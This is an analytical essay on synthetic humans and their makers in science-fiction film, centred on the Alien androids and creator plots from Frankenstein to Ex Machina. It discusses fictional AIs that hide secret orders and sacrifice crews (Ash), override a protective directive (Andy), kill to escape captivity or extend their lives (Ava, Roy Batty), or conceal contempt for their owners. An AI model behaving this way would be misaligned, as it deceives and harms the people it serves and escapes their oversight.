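# Synthetic humans and their creators in science-fiction films, and what the films do to public expectations of AI

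## What films mean by a synthetic human

A synthetic human is a manufactured being in fiction that looks and acts like a person, whatever it is made of. Science-fiction films have shown such beings for about a century, from the robot woman of Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927) to the "synthetics" who work beside human crew members in the *Alien* horror series, which began in 1979. In many such stories, someone builds a being to serve, and the being betrays its makers, outgrows them or takes their place. Scientists and legislators have suspected for some years that these stories influence what the public believes about artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make machines do the sorts of things that minds do.

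A synthetic human in these films is a being that was made in a workshop, laboratory or factory and can pass for a person, at least at a glance or in a short conversation. It can be metal or flesh, with or without feelings, and it need not mean harm. Some writers have defined the figure more strictly. Philip K. Dick, whose novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968) became the film *Blade Runner*, once described the android as "a thing somehow generated to deceive us in a cruel way". But Barlow (1991) points out in an essay on Dick's work that he could not keep to this description, because over the years his androids came to seem more human and his humans more like androids. Defining synthetic humans by their cruelty or inner life also settles in advance a question that many of these films leave open.

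### Androids, cyborgs and uploaded minds

An android is a robot built to look as human as possible. A humanoid robot has a human shape, with a head, a trunk and limbs, but is plainly a machine, like the gold-plated C-3PO of *Star Wars*. Engineers build both. At the 2005 World Exposition in Japan, according to Scientific American's *Android Science*, visitors could see at once that nearly every robot on display was artificial. The exception was Repliee Q1expo, a blinking android by the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro that looked like a woman for a few seconds when seen from several metres away.

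SF Encyclopedia's *Androids* describes a convention in written science fiction that an android is an artificial human made of organic substance and a robot is a mechanical one. It adds that some films ignore this convention. The term "synthetic human" covers both, which is useful because films often show what artificial people can do without explaining how they were made.

A cyborg, unlike a synthetic human, starts as a living person. Clynes and Kline coined the word in *Cyborgs and Space* (1960) for a body with built-in devices that regulate it without conscious effort. They wanted to adapt astronauts to space instead of surrounding them with an earthlike environment. One of their proposals was a sensor that would read blood pressure, compare it with a target and release a drug to correct the difference. The closest they came to showing a working example was a photograph of a 220-gram rat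 with a small drug pump under its skin. General usage has since widened the term to any hybrid of human and machine, and SF Encyclopedia's *Cyborgs* counts people with prosthetic limbs as elementary cases. The dialogue in *The Terminator* (1984) calls the killer a cyborg because he has living tissue over a metal skeleton, but he is a synthetic human because he was never a living person.

An uploaded mind is a human mind that someone has copied or moved into a computer or an artificial body. Stuff's *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us* (2024) finds the idea in a cluster of films from 2013 to 2015, including *Transcendence* and *Chappie*. In such stories, the mind comes from a person who was born and grew up, and only the computer or body that holds it is manufactured. *Alien: Earth* has cyborgs, synthetics and "hybrids", which are humanoid robots that carry a human consciousness. Only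 the body of a hybrid meets the definition of a synthetic human.

### Three hard cases

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a Czech play of 1920 that appeared in English in 1923. Its robots are made from a substance that behaves like living matter, and they contain no machinery. Old Rossum, a physiologist, discovered the substance, and young Rossum, an engineer, reduced the human design to what contributes to work. By the time the play opens, the factory mixes paste for a thousand robots at a time, prepares livers and brains in vats, spins nerves and veins in a mill, and sells the workers for $150 each, clothes included.

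The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* look human enough to fool a visitor in the first act. Helena Glory, who campaigns for the robots' welfare, meets the typist Sulla, takes her for a girl and accuses the general manager, Domin, of a hoax. Domin offers to have Sulla cut open as proof. A few minutes later Helena meets five of the factory's human managers, assumes that they are robots and urges them to demand a better life. Most of the play's robots are less convincing than Sulla. A note on the characters gives them expressionless faces and mechanically exact movements, and reserves "a touch of humanity" for Sulla and two others. Sulla is clearly a synthetic human, while the labouring models have human bodies but only partly human manners.

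Audiences soon forgot that Čapek's robots were made by chemistry. In a 1935 newspaper column, published in English as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (1996), he complained that people now pictured robots with metal limbs and cogwheels inside. He refused all responsibility for a Moscow film he had just read about, in which mechanical robots trample the world. His own robots, he wrote, were "not mechanisms", and he found it absurd and an insult to life to think that life or rebellion could awaken in a machine. He ended the column by conceding defeat, and his play is still the most famous source of the idea that machines will rise against people.

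Replicants, the artificial people of *Blade Runner* (1982), are biological organisms engineered by a company. The screenwriters took the name from the replication of cells. Replicants are physically indistinguishable from adult humans, so the film's police identify them with the fictional Voight-Kampff test, which provokes emotional responses and checks for abnormal ones. They are synthetic humans by any definition, but it is less clear whether they are AI. Isabella Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, lists them among the screen's artificial intelligences but concedes that they are not AI "in the strict sense", since no part of them is a computer. Any claim that the film shaped what viewers expect of computers therefore assumes that they took its engineered organisms to represent computers.

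HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), talks, plays chess, appears to have a will of its own and kills most of the crew, but it falls outside the definition because it has no human form, only camera lenses and a calm voice. Samantha, the operating system in *Her* (2013), is excluded for the same reason. Joi, the holographic girlfriend in *Blade Runner 2049* (2017), is harder to classify because she looks human but has no physical body. She only just qualifies, though a flickering hologram will not pass for a person for long. Hermann, following earlier film scholars, sorts AI films into two basic storylines, one about a machine with a body that tries or pretends to be human and one about a computer system that seeks to rule people. HAL is still relevant because complaints about misleading films usually cover both.

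### From Frankenstein to Ex Machina

The wish for artificial servants is older than film. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report by Britain's national academy of sciences and a Cambridge research centre, begins its history with the golden attendants that the god Hephaestus makes for himself in Homer's *Iliad*. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the maker is a student of science who assembles a creature of flesh and then faces its anger. In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, an industry makes and sells artificial people as a class of workers, and the play's word "robot" derives from *robota*, Czech for compulsory labour. *Metropolis* brought the figure to the screen as a metal machine that is given the face of a living woman so that it can impersonate someone people already trust.

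In *2001*, the computer HAL has a humanlike mind but no human body. The replicants in *Blade Runner*, by contrast, have bodies so convincing that only a test of their emotional responses can expose them, and the detective who hunts them may be one himself. More recent films have used the audience's knowledge in different ways. In *Ex Machina* (2015), the robot Ava has visible mechanical parts from her first scene, and the story depends on viewers ceasing to care about them.

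### Why films give the machine a body

The Royal Society's report offers three explanations for the human shape of fictional AI. People in the West tend to regard humans as the most intelligent animals, so they imagine other intelligences, including gods and angels, in human form. Stories also tend to give machines human jobs, so a mechanical servant or translator looks like the person it replaces. The third explanation applies most directly to film and television, because visual drama requires bodies and the simplest way to put a machine into a human drama is to have a person play it.

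Films cast human actors as synthetic humans for practical reasons as much as artistic ones. An actor costs less than a convincing mechanical puppet and can improvise, weep and share a scene. SF Encyclopedia's *Robots* suggests that robots are perhaps the most common science-fiction device in drama for this reason. In Hermann's view, writers start with the dramatic story they want and devise the kind of AI it requires, rather than finding the story in the technology.

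A human body lets a director hide that a character is artificial, which would be impossible with HAL. A novelist has to choose words carefully to conceal this, whereas a director needs only to film an actor. When the Theatre Guild staged *R.U.R.* in New York, Mary Bonestell played the robot Sulla, so Helena's protest that Sulla was a girl like her was true of the person on the stage, and the audience could tell otherwise only from the dialogue. *Alien* lets viewers watch a crew member for most of the film before they learn that he is a machine. *Ex Machina* openly presents Ava as a robot. Hermann explains that its makers avoided the metal, gold and white plastic of earlier screen robots because the audience has to understand that Ava is a robot and then let the idea fall away, as the young programmer testing her does.

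Casting an actor as a robot gives the robot a sex, and the Royal Society's report notes that film robots are often exaggerated men, like the Terminator, or conventionally beautiful women, like Ava. Viewers find it easy to identify with the robots of the television series *Westworld* because they are watching people express human emotions, so the warmth and quick understanding on screen are evidence only of what performers can do. Not all of the best-known fictional machines look human, however. When the German Informatics Society asked a representative sample of Germans in 2019 to name the best-known and most influential AIs in science fiction, the leading answers included the Terminator and the android Data from *Star Trek*, but also R2-D2, a squat robot that communicates in beeps, and KITT, a talking car.

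A human body also lets the machine represent people. Hermann reads most artificial people on screen as stand-ins for mistreated groups who want to be recognized as full persons, and takes the replicants as a comment on an economy that treats workers as goods. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, a computational study of the genre, similarly associates human-like AI with stories about slavery, discrimination and fear of other peoples, and machine-like AI with fear of devices that run out of control. On this reading, a film about androids may have very little to do with computers, though its audience can still take it literally.

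### AI in late 2026

The AI that people actually use in late 2026 is mostly software without a body. The best-known systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are programs that developers train on enormous collections of text and images. They respond to questions and instructions with words, pictures or computer code, and many can also operate other software, search for information and work through long tasks step by step. People interact with them through text in a window or by voice. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2025) classes ChatGPT as "non-embodied". *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists examples of AI with a body, including self-driving cars, drones, industrial robots, robotic dogs and humanoid robots, few of which look like people. In 2025 the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, was still discussing how to move humanoid robots from pilot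 programmes into wide use. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that a layperson can easily tell today's humanoid robots from people. Robots that nobody could tell apart from a healthy person remain speculative.

### The question of influence

In 2018 a UK House of Lords committee wrote that a non-specialist might be forgiven for picturing AI as a humanoid robot, or at least as a clever disembodied voice that helps with all kinds of tasks, and it called popular portrayals "light-years away" from the reality (quoted in Hermann). Of the two, only the voice has since become an ordinary product. The Royal Society's report of the same year warned that too much emphasis on humanoid machines could distort public debate and, through it, the funding and regulation of research. The report drew on four workshops with more than 150 experts, so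 its warning is informed opinion about audiences, not a measurement of them. Whether the warning is right depends on whether these films change what people believe about AI, which researchers can study.

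## The androids of the Alien films and whom they obey

The *Alien* films show several very different kinds of artificial people. Seven films and a television series follow people who meet the xenomorph, a parasite that grows inside a human body and kills its host when it bursts out. The conglomerate Weyland-Yutani, which its employees call "the Company", wants the creature as a weapon and often has an android present. For the people who work beside these androids, it matters whether they know that a colleague is a machine, who gives it orders, whether anyone can change those orders, and whether it has earned their trust.

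### Ash, the company man

In *Alien* (1979), Mother, the computer of the freighter *Nostromo*, wakes the crew of seven from artificial sleep to investigate a signal. Nobody else in the crew knows that the science officer, Ash, played by Ian Holm, is a machine. In dialogue reproduced on the site Movie Mistakes, the captain, Dallas, tells Ellen Ripley, his third in command, that he had flown five times with another science officer, whom the company replaced with Ash two days before departure. When Ripley says that she doesn't trust Ash, Dallas replies that he doesn't trust anybody.

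Den of Geek's *Ian Holm's Ash is the Scariest Monster in Alien* reviews what Ash does before anyone finds him out. When the engineer Parker objects that answering signals is not in his contract, Ash quotes the clause under which a crew that refuses loses all its pay. When the crewman Kane returns with a creature clamped to his face, Ripley keeps the airlock shut under quarantine rules, but Ash opens it. He scans Kane's body and seems not to notice what is growing there. When the young xenomorph bursts out, still small enough to kill, he stops Parker from attacking it. At the time, each act has an innocent explanation, since Ash could be a stickler for rules, a kind man or a curious scientist.

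After Dallas disappears, Ripley questions Mother and finds an order that puts the return of the organism first and describes the crew as expendable. Ash attacks her and tries to choke her with a rolled-up pornographic magazine. Parker knocks his head off, and the survivors reconnect it to ask what his special order was. Ash replies that bringing back the creature had priority and that all other priorities were "rescinded", and Parker curses first the company and then Ash. The word "rescinded" suggests that Ash once had ordinary duties towards the crew, which the company cancelled.

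Dan O'Bannon's original screenplay for *Alien*, from a story he had worked out with Ronald Shusett, had no android. Two of the film's producers, Walter Hill and David Giler, rewrote it. In *David Giler*, a 1979 magazine interview, Giler told Lovell that they "added Ash and the robot subplot" and turned a crew of military types into working people. Hill told Martin (1979), in *Walter Hill Starlog Interview 1979*, that the two of them took the script through five drafts. The Writers Guild gave O'Bannon sole credit for the screenplay, so the film does not credit Hill and Giler as writers, although they invented the android. Shusett had a low opinion of their other changes, but in a 2003 documentary he praised the robot and said that the whole idea was theirs. According to No Film School, O'Bannon thought the character was unnecessary.

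Giler and Hill did not tell either interviewer what the robot was for. Years later, in a tribute that Syfy published after Holm's death, Giler said only that they had written the part for Holm after admiring him in Franco Zeffirelli's *Jesus of Nazareth*. The director, Ridley Scott, has given more reasons, all decades after the film was made. One practical reason, he told the Los Angeles Times (2024) in *The makers of 'Alien: Romulus' defend their AI-resurrected Ian Holm*, was that he could not show much of the monster without digital effects and was running out of quick scares. The discovery that Ash was artificial gave the story a new one.

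His other reason concerns the ship's owners. GeekTyrant's *Ridley Scott Opens Up About His Biggest Fear While Making ALIEN* quotes him as saying that he borrowed from HAL, the computer in *2001*, which knows that its masters value the journey above the crew. He wanted the "company man" to be someone who would chat and drink coffee with the others and whom they would never suspect, rather than a black box. In Den of Geek's *Ridley Scott interview*, given while he was promoting *Blade Runner 2049*, he added that people on a ten-year voyage are fragile and the ship is extremely valuable, so its owners would want "a protector of the investment" like Ash on board.

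### Bishop's promise and Call's secret

*Aliens* (1986), which James Cameron wrote and directed, takes place 57 years later, when ships routinely carry androids. The marines who take Ripley back to the creature's planet know that Bishop (Lance Henriksen) is one, but nobody thought to tell her. She finds out at a meal, when he cuts his finger and bleeds white, and she orders him to keep away from her. Bishop, who prefers the term "artificial person", explains that Ash's model was always "a bit twitchy" and that he cannot harm a human being or, by failing to act, let one come to harm. This is almost exactly the First Law of Robotics, which the novelist Isaac Asimov devised for his robot stories in the 1940s.

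Ripley has only Bishop's word for it, and an android with a secret order could have made the same promise. Cameron encourages her doubt by showing Bishop bent over a dead parasite and calling it magnificent, a shot that Film Stories' *Alien: Romulus and 45 years of fascinating androids* takes as a deliberate echo of Ash. The traitor, however, is Carter Burke, a human employee of the company. Nicholson (2014), in *The Horrific 'Mother/ Monster' and the Spaces Between*, describes how Burke releases a parasite to implant embryos in Ripley and in Newt, an orphaned girl, so that he can carry the creatures through quarantine inside their bodies and sell them as weapons. Ripley first suspects Burke when she tells Bishop to destroy the specimens and he answers that Burke has ordered him to keep them alive for the company's laboratories. Ash had hidden a similar order until three of the crew were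 dead.

Bishop later volunteers to crawl through a long pipe to call down a rescue craft by remote control. Near the end, Ripley reaches the landing platform with Newt, finds the craft gone and curses him, but a moment later he flies it up to meet them. The alien queen then tears him in half. Even then, he keeps Newt from being sucked into space. Ripley never gets a chance to check the rule, but by this point she trusts him because of what she has seen him do.

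In Cameron's original treatment, Bishop stays in orbit and refuses to collect the survivors, because his programming will not let him risk spreading the creatures to the rest of humanity. A rule to protect people can therefore lead a machine to abandon some of them, depending on how the machine applies it. By contrast, Henriksen's performance makes the android seem anxious to be liked. Film Stories reports that the actor drew on his memories of being a street kid in New York.

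In *Alien 3* (1992), Ripley reconnects the wrecked android Bishop to learn what happened to her ship. He tells her that the company knows everything, then asks her to switch him off. Later a man with Bishop's face arrives, introduces himself as the android's human designer and asks her to give up the creature inside her. She has learned to trust the android, but the man works for the company, and she kills herself rather than go with him.

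Call, the android played by Winona Ryder in *Alien Resurrection* (1997), takes orders from nobody, yet she is more concerned about the human race than anyone else in her party. Other robots designed her model, which disliked taking orders, and the government recalled it. She and others like her have burned out the modems that linked them to outside computers. Posing as a young human mechanic on a smugglers' ship, she boards a military research ship to kill Ripley's clone before the army can use her to breed xenomorphs. Her shipmates learn that she is an android when a scientist shoots her and she comes back alive. The clone then remarks that she should have guessed, since "no human being is that humane".

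The prequels *Prometheus* (2012) and *Alien: Covenant* (2017) tell the story of the android David and his creator, Peter Weyland.

### Rook and Ian Holm's face

Fede Álvarez's *Alien: Romulus* (2024) is set between the first two films and has two androids. Rook is the science officer of an abandoned company research station, where a xenomorph has torn him in half. He is plainly not human, and he is open about his loyalty to the company. He wants it to receive a substance that its scientists extracted from the creatures. He thinks the substance will improve a human species that is, in his words, "simply too fragile" for life in space.

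Rook has Ian Holm's face, although Holm died in 2020. Two earlier drafts describe Rook as a red-haired, motherly female android with much the same role and many of the same lines, according to Alien vs. Predator Galaxy's *From Script to Screen*. Álvarez told the Los Angeles Times that he had already planned a ruined android torso when his team asked whose face it should have. They considered the earlier androids and chose Holm because he was the only one who had not reappeared. In The National's *Reviving surprise character for Alien: Romulus was Ridley Scott's idea* (2024), Álvarez credits Scott with the choice, but in the Los Angeles Times account he first approached Holm's widow, Sophie de Stempel, and then discussed it with Scott, and both were enthusiastic.

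The crew built an animatronic puppet, which puppeteers operated on set. Álvarez says they did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, depending on the shot, and that his team then improved the eyes and mouth with computer graphics. The actor Daniel Betts performed the part on set while the crew recorded his face, and the filmmakers used generative AI to make his voice sound more like Holm's. Some viewers called the result "digital necromancy". Álvarez answered that the family had given permission, that Rook is a new character who shares only a likeness with Ash, and that hiring an actor would have been much cheaper.

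He also wanted the audience to distrust the character because of his face. *People* quotes him as saying that he was playing with the audience's prejudice, because those who know the first film will know "that he shouldn't be trusted". At least one reviewer responded this way. Mind Matters' *Alien: Romulus News Flash* (2024) says the character is clearly Ash and calls him Ash from then on. Viewers who distrust Rook because he looks like Ash are right, since he is just as loyal to the company, but Ripley was wrong to distrust Bishop because of her experience with Ash.

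### Andy before and after the module

*Romulus* uses its second android, Andy (David Jonsson), to test what people can infer from a familiar face. Andy is a mining synthetic that the company threw away. The father of Rain Carradine, a young worker in a mining colony, rescued him from a scrapheap and programmed him to protect her. Since the father's death, Rain and Andy have lived as brother and sister. Andy is shy, prone to glitches and fond of bad jokes.

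Film Colossus' *Alien: Romulus Explained* recounts the story in detail. Rain has worked 12,032 hours, enough to complete her contract, when the company doubles the requirement. Her friends want to take sleep chambers from the derelict station overhead and escape to Yvaga, a planet outside the company's control. They need Andy because he can connect to the station's computers. During the trip, her friend Bjorn tells Andy what Rain has kept from him, that Yvaga does not admit synthetics and she will have to leave him behind. Andy replies that what is best for Rain is best for him. Bjorn is cruel to Andy because another synthetic sealed off a section of the mine during a gas leak, which saved a dozen people but killed three, including Bjorn's mother.

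On the station, the group sets off a lockdown, and Andy lacks the clearance to open the doors. Rain takes a module from Rook's body and puts it into Andy's to give him access. The module also makes him stronger, faster and more articulate, and it replaces his directive to protect Rain with one to act in the best interest of the company. His memories and face stay the same.

Before the swap, Rain had good reason to trust Andy's intentions. She knew the directive her father had given him, and Andy's behaviour over the years had matched it. She had less reason to trust his competence, because he froze under pressure. Her friends had much less reason to trust him, since the directive covered only Rain and they could count on Andy only when their safety also served hers. Rain could not tell much from his willingness to stay behind, because a devoted brother might have given the same answer as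 a machine that could give no other.

Rain had no good reason to expect Andy's loyalty to last. His affection and their shared past had made her feel secure, but his purpose depended on a replaceable module. Anyone who had another module and could reach the socket could change that purpose, and Rain herself did so within minutes, by accident.

After the swap, Rain could rely on Andy's abilities more than ever, and on his help wherever her interests and the company's coincided. He still knew the way, could open the doors and had reason to get the company's property off the station. But she could no longer predict from her years with him what he would do if those interests conflicted. He also remembered everything about her, so he now knew her far better than she knew him. His new manner was at least a warning. Salon (2024) notes that he tells Rain she will not see him as a child any more,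 and *Alien Romulus and Dehumanization*, an essay on the fan site Perfect Organism, treats his calling Rook "Sir" as the telling detail.

In *Alien: Romulus*, Rain's friend Kay is trapped in a room with a xenomorph, and Andy does not open the door. When Rain asks how he could do that, he replies, "What? Leave someone behind?" His directive to serve the company explains why he keeps the door closed, but it explains the reproach less easily. Film Colossus therefore reads the whole episode as a picture of Andy's anger. The episode begins soon after he learns that Rain meant to abandon him, and it ends when she risks her life to go back for him and removes the module that gave him the directive. Andy could also have mentioned her betrayal simply to end the argument, without feeling angry.

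Without the module, Andy might also have kept the door shut, because his whole duty was to Rain and opening it could have let the creature reach her. The synthetic in Bjorn's story closed off part of a mine to save the greater number, and nothing in the story suggests that it did so for the company's profits. Kay would have suffered the same fate whichever of these reasons Andy had acted on. The module changed which arguments could persuade him, because Rain's distress now mattered to him only as it affected the company.

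Once the module is removed, Andy is himself again, and he and Rain apologize to each other. Rain later gives him a new directive, to do what is best for both of them. Film Colossus takes this as proof that they are equals, while Film Stories sees it as giving him the freedom to look after himself as well as her. On either reading, Rain still issues the directive. She has used her control over Andy to give him some standing to oppose her, so she can no longer expect him to accept being scrapped for her sake.

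### Synths and hybrids in Alien: Earth

*Alien: Earth* (2025), a television series set shortly before the first film, breaks the link between androids and Weyland-Yutani. Several corporations compete, and each has its own machines. Kirsh (Timothy Olyphant) is an android, or "synth", who serves a company called Prodigy. Prodigy probably built him as well, according to Britt (2025) in *Alien: Earth Has Totally Changed Alien Robot Canon*. Everyone knows he is an android. He looks after Prodigy's hybrids with what seems to be a form of care, but SlashFilm's *Android, Hybrid, Or Cyborg?* notes that he privately despises his human masters.

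The hybrids were terminally ill children until Prodigy gave them adult bodies. When Wendy, the first of them, meets her human brother again, he takes her for an ordinary synth because he hears that she has white blood. Hybrids begin with a child's habits of obedience rather than a directive like Andy's, and Prodigy made the bodies that keep them alive. By the end of the first season, they have turned on Prodigy's young owner.

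The series also plays on what viewers have learned from Ash. It opens on the *Maginot*, a Weyland-Yutani ship bringing alien specimens to Earth with a synth and a cyborg on board. The crew distrust the synth. As SlashFilm points out, the cyborg, Morrow, has the task of getting the specimens home, though viewers might expect the synth to be carrying the company's secret instructions.

| Character | Do people know? | Who gives the orders? | Can the orders change? | Does the character earn trust? |
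|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash (*Alien*) | No, until the fight with Parker | Weyland-Yutani, secretly | Yes; the special order cancelled his other priorities | No |
| Bishop (*Aliens*) | Yes, though Ripley learns late | The marines, and Burke for the company | Yes, within a rule against harm that he describes as fixed | Yes, through his actions |
| Call (*Alien Resurrection*) | No, until she survives a shooting | Nobody | She burned out her link to outside computers | Yes |
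| Rook (*Alien: Romulus*) | Yes | Weyland-Yutani, openly | The film shows no change | No |
| Andy (*Alien: Romulus*) | Yes | Rain's father, then the company, then Rain | Yes, through a module or a new command | Yes, except while he has Rook's module |
| Kirsh (*Alien: Earth*) | Yes | Prodigy | Unclear | Only in part, since he hides his contempt |
| Wendy and the hybrids (*Alien: Earth*) | Prodigy's staff know; her brother is mistaken at first | Prodigy, at first | They come to refuse them | With her brother, yes; with Prodigy, no |

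### Disobedience, bad masters and hidden instructions

Few of the androids in the Alien films are rogues, though people tend to use that word for any dangerous machine in a film. Call is the clearest case of a machine that disobeys, and she does it to save people. Ash disobeys Ripley at the airlock, but he is obeying the company. Rook never disobeys anyone with authority over him. Ash and Rook are dangerous because they carry out a bad master's wishes extremely well.

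An android's instructions can be bad, hidden, or both. Ash's are both. Rook's are bad, but he discusses them freely. Bishop receives an order from Burke that is as bad as any in the first film, but he tells Ripley about it as soon as the subject comes up, which gives her the chance to act. Call has a secret but means no harm to people in general. If the crew of the *Nostromo* had read Ash's order on the first day, they could have left Kane outside or locked Ash up. Openness helps Rain's group much less, since they know exactly what Rook wants and still have to fight their way off his station.

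The remedies can also work against each other. Giving owners firmer control over their androids would guard against disobedience, but it would not have made Ash any safer, because his owner had already judged the crew expendable. In *Romulus*, an android is controlled through a module in a socket, which anyone who installs one can use. Rain loses Andy's loyalty when she changes his module, and later regains it the same way.

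### The company or the android

Much of the writing on these films treats the company as the real villain. Britt, in *What Is Your Prime Directive?*, finds the first film's darkest revelation in the company's wish to obtain the creature, and Nicholson sees in the company's order the power of corporations and governments to define people's bodies. The plots support this reading. In *Alien*, the company installs Ash two days before departure, and he quotes a contract that it wrote. In *Aliens*, the android is not treacherous, and a human employee tries to do what Ash did. In *Romulus*, the company has trapped Rain before any android threatens her. Eden (2025), in *Alien: Romulus and the Problematic Saviour*, argues that the film stops treating the company and the xenomorphs as distinct metaphors for social organization, with Rook as the voice of a pathological rationalism.

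Andy is the best evidence for this reading, because the film changes his directive and keeps nearly everything else about him constant. He is gentle before the new module changes his directive, ruthless while it is installed, and gentle again once Rain removes it. SlashFilm's *Alien: Romulus Proves That The Entire Series Has Always Been About One Thing* extends the point to Ash, whose special order may have altered him as the module alters Andy. Ash does speak of priorities that the company rescinded, but *Alien* doesn't show what he was like before the order.

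The case against Ash himself rests on things he did not need to do. The company's order made the crew expendable, but it did not require him to push a pornographic magazine into Ripley's mouth, a slow and clumsy way to kill her that gives the others time to reach her. The Den of Geek essay on Ash also points to his hostile stare when Ripley questions his authority, and raises the possibility that he absorbed his makers' prejudices. Film Stories describes the speech of his severed head, which offers the survivors sympathy and praises the creature that is killing them, as triumphant and even smug. It concludes that he resents the people around him and has taken the alien's side. Kirsh's private contempt fits the same pattern, as does David's in the prequels.

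Scott agrees that there is more in Ash than obedience. In the *Blade Runner 2049* interview he said that Ash was asexual but that violence had somehow provoked a sexual urge in him. He compared this to a computer that is given too much data, becomes stressed and can start to hate the person who supplied it. He also said that he had invented the scene on the morning of the shoot and that none of it was in the script. The two readings of Ash therefore come partly from different people. Hill and Giler wrote an android who works for the company. Scott liked that idea and has often explained it, but on set he also gave the android desires of his own. Whether viewers come away afraid of the company or of the machine, they are responding to something that one of the filmmakers put there.

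Across the series, the evidence points to the company as the source of the danger, since Bishop, Call and the unaltered Andy are all artificial and none of them threatens the people they travel with. An android is still useful to the company's plan. Burke, who is human, wants money for himself, has to improvise and makes enough mistakes for Ripley to catch him. Ash has no share of the profits and no fear of the creature, and the company can change his priorities with a message. A firm that wanted to sacrifice its own crew would have trouble finding a human science officer as dependable. *Alien: Earth* weakens this argument through Morrow, who began life as a human and is just as determined to deliver the specimens.

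## The plot of the creator and the created being

Viewers learn little about who built Ash, Bishop or Andy, but the *Alien* prequels *Prometheus* and *Alien: Covenant* show the android David living with the man who made him, serving him, outliving him and coming to despise him. His story is a creator plot, in which someone makes a thinking being and must then answer to it. Such plots are much older than film. The maker is nearly always a man, and the plots differ mainly in his motive, what he owes the being, what it demands of him, and how the story ends.

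### Frankenstein's debt

Victor Frankenstein, the student in Mary Shelley's novel, imagines a new species that will bless him as its source, and thinks no father will ever have deserved so much gratitude from a child. *Of Gods and Men* (Pekşen, 2021) compares his ambitions with those of the old man who pays for the voyage in *Prometheus*. Victor is also grieving. The political scientist Eileen Hunt said in WBUR's radio discussion *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?* (2025) that his mother's death sets him to work. Shelley herself lost a premature baby daughter in March 1815 and dreamed of warming her back to life.

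Victor owes the creature some care and gives him none. When the creature opens his eyes, Victor runs away in horror, and two years pass before they speak. An essay on technophobia from Aberystwyth University, drawing on the political theorist Langdon Winner, treats this flight from responsibility as central to the book. The creature learns to talk by spying on a poor family, the De Laceys, and secretly gathers firewood for them. The blind old father talks to him kindly, but the others come home, see him and drive him out.

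In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, the creature meets Victor on an Alpine glacier and offers him a bargain: "Do your duty towards me, and I will do mine towards you". He wants a female companion as ugly as himself and promises to take her far away from people. He has already murdered Victor's young brother. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," he says. This claim obviously serves his interests and rests mostly on his own account, though nobody in the book refutes it.

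Victor agrees to the bargain and goes to a remote Scottish island to build the companion. Shortly before he finishes, he imagines the couple having children who threaten the human race, and he tears her body apart while the creature watches. The creature then kills Victor's bride and best friend. Victor hunts him to the Arctic and dies there, and the creature weeps over the body.

Later versions changed the cause of the violence. In James Whale's film of 1931, Frankenstein's assistant brings him a criminal's brain, so the audience can blame the creature's crimes on that. The novel has no such brain, no assistant and no switch to throw, according to the essay from Aberystwyth. The comparison with machines is much older than the film. Hunt cites the biographer Miranda Seymour, who found that newspapers in the late 1820s and 1830s used Frankenstein as a metaphor for Charles Babbage's calculating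 engines.

### *Metropolis*, *Blade Runner*, *Ex Machina* and *A.I.*

In *Metropolis*, the inventor Rotwang builds a machine woman to replace Hel, who left him for Joh Fredersen, the master of the city, and died giving birth to Fredersen's son. Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over* places Rotwang, with his wild white hair and artificial hand, between the alchemists of legend and Dr. Strangelove. Fredersen wants to discredit Maria, who preaches patience to the workers, so he orders Rotwang to give the robot her face. Rotwang obeys but means to use the robot to ruin Fredersen.

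The robot in *Metropolis* makes no demands. Disguised as Maria, it urges the workers to wreck the machines, which floods their own homes. The crowd burns it at the stake, and its inventor, Rotwang, falls to his death from the cathedral. No character owes the robot anything, and most of the harm it does is what someone wanted. The film therefore does not support the idea that artificial beings turn on their makers, although its robot is one of the most famous in cinema.

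In *Blade Runner*, Eldon Tyrell's company makes replicants and sells them for dangerous work in colonies beyond Earth. Its designers suspected that replicants might develop emotions after a few years, so they limited the latest model to a four-year life. This safety measure gives Roy Batty, a replicant built for combat, his grievance. He returns to Earth illegally, reaches Tyrell's bedroom and asks for more life. Tyrell treats the request as an engineering problem, listing the methods his company has tried and explaining why each one kills the patient. He then tells Batty to be proud of how brightly he has burned. Batty kisses him and crushes his skull.

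Den of Geek's *Androids and AI Are Now the Center of the Franchise* finds that Ridley Scott's films treat creation as a cycle of hubris and disappointment that ends with "an ungrateful and hostile offspring". "Ungrateful" seems a harsh word for Batty in *Blade Runner*, a slave with a four-year lifespan. He is hostile, and he kills people who have done him little or no harm. But minutes before he dies, he also rescues Deckard, the policeman sent to kill him, and asks for nothing in return.

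Nathan, the owner of a search-engine company in Alex Garland's *Ex Machina*, builds Ava because he thinks somebody is bound to make such a machine and he wants to be first. He is also vain. Caleb, a young programmer at his company, remarks that making a conscious machine would belong to the history of gods, and Nathan later misquotes him as having called Nathan a god. Nathan keeps Ava behind glass and intends to erase her memories when he builds the next model. He has invited Caleb to judge whether she has a mind, but his real test is whether she can persuade Caleb to help her escape.

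In *Ex Machina*, Ava escapes after killing Nathan with the help of Kyoko, another robot, whom he uses as a servant. She leaves Caleb locked in the house, although he opened the doors for her. Captivity easily explains Nathan's death, since Caleb has already found a recording of an earlier model beating on a door until her arms broke, but it is a weaker explanation for what happens to Caleb. Ava may have seen him as one more man who watched her through a camera, or may have had no further use for him. Caleb is therefore a better example than Nathan for viewers who fear that an artificial mind might not return kindness.

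Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), developed from a Stanley Kubrick project, is a mournful version of the plot. Its android, also called David, is a boy whose maker, Professor Hobby, modeled him on his own dead son. Early in the film, a colleague asks Hobby what a person would owe to a robot that truly loved them. Hobby avoids the question by asking whether God did not create Adam to love him.

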